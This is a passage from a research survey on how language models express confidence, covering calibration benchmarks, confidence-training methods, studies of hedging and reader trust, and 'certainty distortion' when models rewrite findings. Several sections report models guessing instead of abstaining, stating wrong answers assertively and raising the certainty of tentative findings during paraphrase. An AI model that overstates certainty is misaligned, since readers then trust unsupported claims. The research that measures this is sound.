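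*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models released before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on 200 private questions. The questions are multiple-choice, with four options each, which makes grading much easier. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models.

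A quarter of the questions were practically impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The better models usually gave confidence estimates of about 25% on these, which is appropriate for a guess. That is encouraging, but such questions are easier to recognise than a plausible date that is slightly wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. It would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer, so its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The one human volunteer scored nearly as well, at 0.105, despite being right only 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% for every answer would have given the volunteer a score of 0.208. The volunteer was therefore probably much better than Gemini at knowing which answers to doubt, a difference that isn't visible from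 the Brier scores alone.

Models' confidence estimates seem to be far less accurate when they predict whether they will succeed at something very hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of resolving, with a probability for each. After the researchers removed 13 unsuitable problems, the stated probabilities implied about 54 successes, but the model resolved only nine.

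The model's confidence estimates were very poorly calibrated, but they were useful for distinguishing the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and predicting success at a proof is different from judging a factual claim.

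A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test that gives one point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives none for abstaining. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p - 1$ points on average, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above 0.5. The test therefore rewards a model for correctly judging whether $p$ is above 0.5, but not for distinguishing a claim with a 55% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance.

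Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra led on an earlier set of questions with 44, but the scores aren't comparable because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

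Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of all questions wrong, assuming that partly correct answers score zero. It therefore gives a wrong answer to roughly two in three of the questions it doesn't get right, when it could have abstained. Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. But Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its caution would keep errors out of a report but leave more gaps.

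### From single answers to long text

A page of a report has to be divided into units before its confidence and correctness can be scored, unlike a trivia answer, which can be scored whole. Abbasli and colleagues have a model rewrite each response as claims of at most 15 words, with names in place of pronouns. For example, if a report said of a factory, "It opened in 2019 and employs 900 people", the sentence would become two claims that each name the factory and can be checked separately.

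Zhang and colleagues keep whole sentences instead. This takes less work and is easier to read, but a sentence can be only partly correct, so they give each one an accuracy score from 0 to 10 and compare the confidence with that score.

All four methods can then score the units, with some extra work. Token probabilities require the system to match each rewritten claim to the original words. For agreement, it checks how many of the other responses contain the claim. Abbasli and colleagues combine this share with a score from the model's own assessment:

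$$\mathrm{conf}(c_i) = \alpha\,\mathrm{freq}(c_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ver}(c_i)$$

If a claim appears in six of ten responses and the model's own assessment of it is 0.9, weighting the two equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives a combined score of 0.75. No single weight worked best. On trivia questions, the best $\alpha$ was 0.3 for Mistral 7B and 1 for GPT-4o, which means ignoring GPT-4o's own assessment.

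For GPT-4o, scoring individual claims reduced calibration error from 0.090 to 0.006, but AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, calibration error was higher than with the simplest baseline, although the paper's text reports an improvement for every model.

Their method also had large calibration errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They report an average error rate below 1% as a reader accepts more and more claims in order of confidence. If almost all the claims counted as true, the calibration errors must have come mainly from too little confidence, although the researchers attribute them to models being confidently wrong.

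The last step is to decide which claims are true, and another model usually does this. Liu and Wang use a program that searches for evidence on each claim. Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4o a Wikipedia page or the top ten Google results. Both approaches therefore measure whether the evidence supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true.

The biography audit by Meyer and colleagues shows how much errors in judging whether claims are true can affect the results. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence score for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the 100 claims with Wikipedia without seeing the scores. It marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers checked those by hand and found that only five were. The final labels were 83 supported, five contradicted and 12 without enough evidence to decide.

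Mean confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones. The AUROC for the 88 decided claims was 0.884. It can be this high despite the small gap because it depends only on how the claims rank by confidence. A reader who saw 83% beside a false claim would probably not take it as a warning unless nearby supported claims had visibly higher numbers.

Five contradicted claims are far too few for a reliable estimate, because each one determines a fifth of the AUROC. One of the five had a confidence of at least 0.90. The biographies would be 95% accurate if all 12 undecided claims were true and 83% accurate if all were false. Mean confidence for the decided claims was about 0.91, so the results could indicate slight underconfidence or clear overconfidence.

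The trivia test also had faulty answer keys. One key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the grader marked the correct answer, eight, as wrong. The grader also rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell". Correcting such cases and dropping a disputed question removed five of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and raised its accuracy from 86% to 90.9%. Sonnet's accuracy rose from 88% to 91.9%.

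Errors in the answer key make models look overconfident. If a model gives a correct answer with 95% confidence and the key is wrong, the answer is scored as a confident mistake. The effect is relatively larger for better models, because the same number of key errors makes up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. However, the researchers checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers that the key accepted stayed in the data and would make models look less overconfident.

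### Training models to state confidence in long text

LoVeC and CURE train a model to attach a confidence score to each part of a long answer as it writes. Both studies used small models that wrote from memory, so they show how training can affect a model's judgement of its own knowledge. A writer model in a report pipeline would also need to judge notes it did not write.

LoVeC, the method from Zhang and colleagues, adds a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. One version uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training favours the ones that earn a higher reward. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $f$ is the checker's accuracy score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the core of the reward for a sentence is

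$$f \log c + (1 - f)\log(1 - c)$$

For a false sentence ($f = 0$), this gives −0.1 at 10% confidence, −0.7 at 50% and −2.3 at 90%, so confident errors are penalised heavily. True sentences carry the same penalties in reverse, so stating low confidence everywhere also scores badly. If 70% of a certain kind of sentence are true, the best confidence to state for them is 0.7.

The other version uses preference training, which teaches the model to prefer an answer with the checker's scores over the same answer with random wrong scores. The results below are for Llama 3 8B on biographies, which were not part of the training data. LoVeC had to score fixed text in this test, so it could not improve its results by writing easier sentences.

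| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| LUQ (agreement over samples) | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| LoVeC, preference training | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

LoVeC greatly improved both calibration and discrimination compared with asking the untrained model. Its gain over LUQ was nearly all in calibration, since the two methods' Spearman correlations are almost the same. The calibration comparison somewhat favours LoVeC, because LUQ's raw agreement scores aren't designed as probabilities. Rescaling them on labelled examples might have removed much of LUQ's calibration error without changing its ranking.

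LoVeC still has the practical advantage of needing only one answer, which made it about 20 times faster in the researchers' test. Combining it with LUQ raised Spearman correlation by about five points on average, so each signal contains some information the other lacks. The gain doesn't seem to come from learning the quirks of the test's checker, because in the reinforcement learning version a copy of the small model did the checking during training, while GPT-4o labelled the test data.

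In CURE, from Liu and Wang, the model first reasons about what it knows, including its doubts, and then lists separate claims with a confidence for each. One training stage uses pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence scores, much like LoVeC's preference training. A later stage rewards true claims but ignores the confidence scores, so that the model can become more accurate without learning to inflate them. The reward adds 0.4 for each true claim and subtracts 0.6 for each false one, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true.

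On FactBench, AUROC rose from 0.541 for the original Llama 3.1 8B to 0.667, while calibration error fell only from 0.162 to 0.136. Most of the gain was therefore in how well confidence separated true claims from false ones. The "calibration optimization" stage raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648 but left calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.159 compared with 0.157 before it. At an AUROC of 0.667, a false claim still gets higher confidence than a true one about a third of the time.

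On biographies, CURE raised the accuracy of claims from 45.7% to 65.9% but made the confidence estimates slightly less informative. Calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189, and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. These comparisons are less controlled than LoVeC's because the trained model wrote different claims and the original model's confidence came from token probabilities.

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together, and about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As training made more of the claims true, high confidence was correct more often, and the model learned to assign it to nearly every claim. Accuracy reached 83.9%, almost as high as CURE's 84.4%, but AUROC stayed at about 0.62. Training that makes a model more reliable can therefore make its confidence more uniform, so that its output contains fewer errors but readers have little indication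 of where they are.

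## How confidence is put into words and how readers take it

Most reports express confidence in words rather than printing a probability beside each claim. A system that has an estimate must therefore turn it into a phrase, and readers must infer from that phrase how likely the claim is to be true. Information can be lost at either step, even if the original estimate was good.

### From a probability to a phrase

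A system could word each claim according to its estimate of the probability that the claim is correct. It might state the claim plainly if the estimate is at least 0.9, add "probably" between 0.6 and 0.9, and write "it is unclear whether" below 0.6. Claims with estimates of 0.61 and 0.89 would then both get "probably", so readers couldn't tell from the wording which had the higher estimate.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported a survey in 24 countries in which members of the public took the panel's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended.

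A safer approach is therefore to start from how people read the words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a dataset built this way. A model receives a question and its correct answer, then writes 50 responses, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to a refusal to answer. People then annotate the responses. Because the answer stays the same, differences between the annotations should come from the wording.

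In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to its being true, judging only from the response. They used a language model, Gemini Ultra, to estimate this probability, and compared its estimates for common hedges with a survey of the probabilities people attach to the same phrases. The estimates generally matched the survey. But people interpret each phrase differently, so any single number for "probably" is an average, and many readers would choose a different one.

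### Matching the estimate and matching the truth

With decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, researchers can compare it with the model's own confidence. For a response with $n$ claims, Yona and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}_i - \mathrm{conf}_i\bigr|$$

One way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer is to ask the same question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that don't contradict the original. The answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between that confidence and the answer's decisiveness, which is how certain its wording sounds to readers. Suppose the model's confidence in a factory's opening year is 0.6. "The plant will open in 2027" has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is about 0.6. If readers take "The plant will probably open in 2027" to mean a 70% chance, that version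 scores 0.9.

Now suppose that all 20 answers repeat 2027, but the plant opens in 2029. The plain sentence is perfectly faithful but false, because faithful wording conveys the model's confidence even when that confidence is misplaced. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a rank correlation to compare wording with confidence, and separately uses calibration error and the Brier score to compare confidence with accuracy. Readers of a report need the wording to match the confidence and the confidence to match the accuracy, unless the wording tracks the truth in some other way, such as by hedging on subjects where the model often goes wrong.

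*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) skips the estimate and compares wording directly with the truth. It put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. With a standard prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. Most of the prompts asked for such expressions or for step-by-step reasoning. Across all prompts, answers with assertive phrases such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, while guessing would give 25%. The wording therefore carried some information about the truth, but assertive answers were still wrong nearly half the time.

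Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With a standard prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their repeated answers contradicted each other. The researchers averaged faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence, so that a model couldn't do well just by being sure of most answers. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5, because the average distance between 1 and a confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.5. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

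Asking the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure subjects. But a model that expressed 50% confidence in everything would score 0.75, because 50% is on average only 0.25 away from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 is therefore not evidence that a model hedges in the right places. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative, and Yona and colleagues found that it was weak even in the best cases, as models hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

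### Whether hedges have a stable meaning for the model

These tests rely on how people usually interpret hedges. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but always at the same level of confidence, so a reader could learn what level it indicates. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026).

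They call a hedging phrase an uncertainty marker, and take its meaning for a model to be the average confidence of the sentences in which the model uses it. If $S$ sentences in a dataset contain marker $E$, then

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E}\mathrm{conf}(s)$$

where MIC stands for "marker internal confidence" and the sum covers only sentences containing the marker. If a model writes "perhaps" in three sentences with confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the marker's value is 0.8. That is much higher than most readers would guess, but "perhaps" would still be informative if it kept this value and other markers had different ones.

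The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and open models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. Liu and Cohan prompted them to answer succinctly and to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. They measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, kept markers that appeared at least ten times, and counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. The table gives four of their seven measures for five of the models.

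| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, different dataset | Relative spread of markers | Consistency of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The error is the gap between a marker's average value and the model's confidence in new sentences containing that marker. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 on the same dataset to 0.26 on a different one. A translation table for GPT-5's hedges that worked reasonably well on one kind of question would therefore be off by about 26 percentage points, on average, on another.

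Relative spread is the standard deviation of the markers' values divided by their mean. It was between 0.08 and 0.29 for all 13 models, so different phrases went with rather similar levels of confidence. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's markers had a mean value of 0.9, a spread of 0.08 would put most of them between about 0.83 and 0.97. A model can have small errors without an informative vocabulary because, if every phrase goes with about the same confidence, the confidence is easy to predict from the phrase but the choice of phrase conveys almost nothing.

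The last column gives the average correlation between the order of markers on one dataset and their order on another. It looks more encouraging, with most models scoring at least 0.68, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It didn't fall for every model, and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B stayed at 0.78. For most models, then, the presence of a hedge indicates doubt better than the choice between "likely" and "possibly".

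The markers' values also tended to be higher on datasets where the models were more accurate, with correlations above 0.6 for several models. In a report, "probably" might therefore express more confidence in a section on a well-documented subject than in one on an obscure subject, and a reader couldn't tell the difference from the word alone.

The spread figures may make the newest models look slightly worse than they are. Dividing by the mean raises the relative spread of models that are more consistent overall. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a relative spread of 0.2 if the mean is 0.5, but only 0.11 if it is 0.9. A phrase that a model used only in rare cases of serious doubt could also fall below the ten-appearance cutoff. Neither point explains why the markers' order changes so much between datasets once the plain sentences are removed.

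Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt telling the model that it can sense its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this made the model's wording, as people interpret it, match its confidence better. But the prompt reduced the relative spread from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt can apparently make a model's hedging look more sensible to readers while making its individual hedges harder to tell apart. These results all come from short answers, and Liu and Cohan leave long text to later work.

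### Why the wording is so assured

The way developers grade models may be one reason models guess instead of admitting ignorance. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If developers favour whatever raises these scores, their models will rarely abstain.

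Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right expects to lose 0.6 points by answering. The Artificial Analysis test corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

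The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and it fits Yona and colleagues' finding that models declined to answer only 1% of questions under the standard prompt. But it explains why models answer, not why they sound certain. A grader who checks only the year will give "I think it opened in 2019" and "It opened in 2019" the same mark, so this kind of grading does not reward dropping "I think". The evidence that scoring affects wording will also remain indirect until someone trains comparable models under different scoring rules. LoVeC's results show that a reward can change stated confidence, but that confidence was expressed in numbers rather than words.

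Raters could have a more direct influence on tone. Developers commonly ask raters which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than assertive phrases, and that this reversed in the versions trained on human preferences. They then had an open-source reward model score only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, assertive ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

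The pattern is much weaker in the human judgements behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Assertive phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). So raters slightly preferred plain statements to either hedged or assertive ones, and plain statements are closer to how most synthesised reports read.

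Raters may have rejected some hedged responses because they were worse rather than because they were hedged, since hedged answers were less accurate in Zhou and colleagues' own test of models. The test of the reward model avoids this problem by leaving out the answers, but incomplete answers are unusual input for a reward model, and the researchers tested only one. Their evidence fits a bias against hedging well, but it does not show how much of the assured tone that bias causes.

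A third possible cause is that models imitate the conventions of report prose. Guidelines for such prose often recommend directness. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, asks for research abstracts in "short, direct, and complete sentences" that summarise the results and give the main conclusions. A writer model following such instructions may drop a hedge to save words, whatever the notes contain.

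The evidence for this explanation is thin, because none of these studies kept the facts constant and changed only the genre. Academic articles also contain many hedges, so a model that imitated them closely should hedge too. Those hedges wouldn't necessarily make the wording more informative, since they could be habit. The three explanations are compatible, since plain statements keep a benchmark score intact, please raters and suit the genre.

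### How readers respond to hedges

The effect of an assured tone depends on how readers interpret it. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to questions about obscure capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants said they would rely on nearly 90% of both the answers that began assertively and those that began with a plain statement such as "The answer is". They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. Participants therefore treated plain statements as highly confident, although these contained no expression of confidence.

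In a follow-up with 25 new participants for each version, people played 50 rounds and learned after each whether their decision had been right. When wrong answers were always hedged and right answers always worded assertively, participants decided correctly 97% of the time. In another version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but worded assertively. Participants decided correctly in 76% of those 20 rounds and recovered only to 86% in the last 30, although the wording again matched whether the answers were right. Participants who had instead seen five answers that were correct but hedged recovered to 98%.

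These groups were small, and the researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. The difference between 86% and 98% still suggests that confident errors do more lasting damage than needless hedges. Unlike the players, readers of reports rarely find out which claims were wrong, so they have little chance to learn how a system uses its words.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a more realistic setting. Its 404 participants answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most with the help of responses from a fictional AI search engine. When responses contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that weren't statistically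 significant.

This is awkward for reports, which normally use the impersonal form. However, a significant result for one form but not the other doesn't establish that the two differ. The experiment also assigned hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Participants seem to have done better because they became less willing to accept the system's answers in general, including wrong ones. If nearly all the system's answers had been right, the same hedges could have made people less accurate by leading them to reject correct ones.

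In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and most versions included a short explanation. When people saw the models' usual explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 for the same answers. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' usual wording conveyed little of it.

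Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence would vary widely, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants who were used to better performance had no reason to expect such low accuracy. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

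Steyvers and colleagues then had the models use the phrases "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" regardless of their actual confidence. Participants' trust rose with each step up in stated confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. Here, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they couldn't work out the right answer just from knowing that the model's was doubtful. A report's readers can do more with such a warning if they have time to check the claim elsewhere.

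### How length and polish affect trust

The same experiment varied the length of the explanations. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Short explanations had median lengths of 24 to 34 words depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. Trust rose with each increase in length, but people became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test favoured the hypothesis of no difference.

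These texts are all short compared with a report, and trust may not keep rising at the same rate up to 10,000 words. But the result shows that extra explanation can make an answer more convincing without helping readers judge it better.

*Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and ratings involving 21 diabetes patients and seven physicians. It identified a "fluency illusion", in which polished AI health advice seems more authoritative than its clinical content warrants. The study was not an experiment on trust, so it can't show how much of that impression came from the prose.

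Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, used complete research abstracts, which are closer to a section of a report. They had 69 people with a background in machine learning rate three versions of an abstract: the original, one that a model had edited and one that a model had written from the full paper. Participants couldn't reliably tell which was which, although they were confident in their guesses. They gave the edited versions the best ratings for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones the worst.

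The trust ratings included the statement "Based on the abstract, I trust the research." Editing an abstract adds no evidence to the research, so any increase on this item comes from presentation. The low ratings for fully generated abstracts suggest that readers don't automatically trust whatever a model writes, although the model was Llama 3.1 8B and a stronger model's abstracts might have been rated higher. The study didn't measure whether participants could find errors.

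Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested whether people could tell true text from false. They gave 81 participants short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some summaries were accurate, while others contained polished inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Participants saw each summary with no additional information, with a label saying that AI had written it, or with a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified. They then rated it from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

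| What accompanied the text | Mean rating, fabricated | Mean rating, true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Verification panel | 3.93 | 8.08 |

With no additional information, participants rated the fabricated summaries slightly higher, but the difference was well within chance ($p = 0.43$). The comparison is weaker than it appears because the true summary in this condition was always about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha. People may have found quantum computing harder to believe or judge. The result is still consistent with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that readers can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones by their explanations.

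The verification panel produced the largest gap, but it was always correct because the researchers set it by hand. They also tested an automatic version on 200 model answers, 41 of which another model had judged false. The amount of supporting evidence it found online was no better than chance at detecting the false answers (AUROC 0.47). Most of the questions came from a benchmark of common misconceptions, for which supporting pages are easy to find, so the method might do better on ordinary claims. But participants had trusted the panel most when it showed plenty of verified claims and sources, and an incorrect panel could persuade readers just as easily.

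## How doubt is lost when findings are rewritten and passed on

A hedge can help readers only if it reaches the finished report. A finding first goes through several rewrites, and each one can weaken or remove the words that expressed doubt. Other doubts are never written down, because a model passes on what it chose without indicating how close the decision was.

### One finding in four versions

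Suppose a researcher model reads a trade magazine's article on the battery factory and finds a sentence about when production will start. The table shows how that sentence is worded at each stage, from the article to the executive summary.

| Text | Wording | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Source article | A manager at one supplier said the first production line may open in late 2027 if the grid connection is ready. | |
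| Researcher's notes | First line may open in late 2027 if grid connection ready (supplier). | That the forecast came from one manager |
| Section draft | The first line is expected to open in late 2027, subject to its grid connection. | The supplier as the source; "may" becomes "is expected to" |
| Executive summary | The plant will open in 2027. | The last hedge, the condition and the limit to the first line |

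This example is made up, but every change in it is an ordinary edit. Notes are brief, a section draft reads better without "a manager at one supplier said", and an executive summary has room for about one line per finding.

Later steps are usually done without the source, so they can't restore a detail that was lost early. Readers could still open the article to find out who made the forecast, but only if the summary cites it.

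In *FACTWASH* (2026), Alex Kwon uses the term factwashing for a rewrite that keeps a claim but removes the information that showed how far to trust it. In Kwon's example, an agent hears that someone said Alice had been promoted and stores the promotion in memory as a fact. Alice is later given access she should never have had. Checking only whether the stored claim appears in the source would not reveal the error. Kwon found that 55% of the memory entries based on conversational hearsay lost such information, compared with 7% of those based on business email.

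### Certainty distortion

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text when they rewrite it with the aim of keeping its meaning. They call this certainty distortion. If $c(x)$ is the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, from 0 to 1, the change between an original $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$ is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

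and the rate of certainty distortion over $N$ pairs of texts is the share with any change at all:

$$\mathrm{CD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\delta_i \neq 0]$$

The rate counts changes in both directions and ignores their size, so turning "may" into "probably" counts as much as turning "may" into "will".

$c(x)$ can't be read directly off a text, and the existing classifiers gave almost everything a high score. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts without being told which was the original. It first reasoned about the signs of certainty in each text, then placed the pair on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts favoured different texts, they counted the pair as unchanged.

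To check this judge, 129 annotators rated a total of 240 pairs on the same scale. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the annotators' average, while a typical annotator's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore at least as good as one person, but one person isn't very reliable at this task. Random mistakes by the judge would also raise the distortion rate, because a wrongly perceived change in either direction counts as distortion, but they are less likely to explain a consistent tilt in one direction.

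The main tests used 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 individual sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Models paraphrased the scientific findings or rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. They paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for patients. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which certainty changed.

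| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

For comparison, the same judge flagged a change in 23.9% of real news sentences about the same scientific findings. The comparison isn't controlled, because journalists had other goals and sometimes other information, but it suggests that the judge doesn't flag a change in nearly every sentence.

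Qwen, Claude and Gemini increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they decreased it, in both science and medicine. GPT-5.4 nano increased and decreased certainty roughly equally often for scientific findings, but increased it three times as often as it decreased it for X-ray findings. Llama was balanced on scientific findings and tended to reduce certainty for X-ray findings.

The changes also depended on how certain the original was. In the scientific tasks, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative findings and lowered that of 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since a confident sentence can't be made much more confident. But both changes narrow the gap between tentative and well-established findings, so readers could find it harder to tell them apart from a report's wording even if its average certainty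 stayed the same.

The added certainty would be less of a problem if it reflected the models' knowledge, but there was no sign that it did. The researchers asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and the answers had a correlation of about −0.1 with the changes in certainty.

Genre seems to matter more. The two scientific tasks started from the same sentences and changed only the style, a kind of test missing from the evidence on why models sound assured. Averaged over the five models, certainty increased in 26.7% of paraphrases and 39.7% of news rewrites, while it decreased in about 24% of each. Nearly all the extra distortion in the news rewrites was therefore towards greater certainty. Claude and Gemini often followed the conventions of science journalism, using openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". The conventions of executive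 summaries may have a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into wide use, while assertive words stayed about as common. This may be because models remove hedges when they help with writing, but authors may also have changed their own habits.

### Larger models, longer texts and repeated rewriting

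Belem and colleagues tested larger models on two of the tasks. On news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but on paraphrasing X-ray findings it hardly changed, from 29.1% to 27.4%. Models commonly raise certainty more often than they lower it, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite on news. Of all its news rewrites, 15.1% raised the certainty of the findings and 31.0% lowered it, for a total of 46.1% that changed it.

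Using larger models may not be enough to solve the problem. *When Less is More* (2026) tested how models compress text and found that larger models kept the gist better but were less sensitive to exact relations in the source. The tests covered, among other things, which part of a sentence a qualifier applies to.

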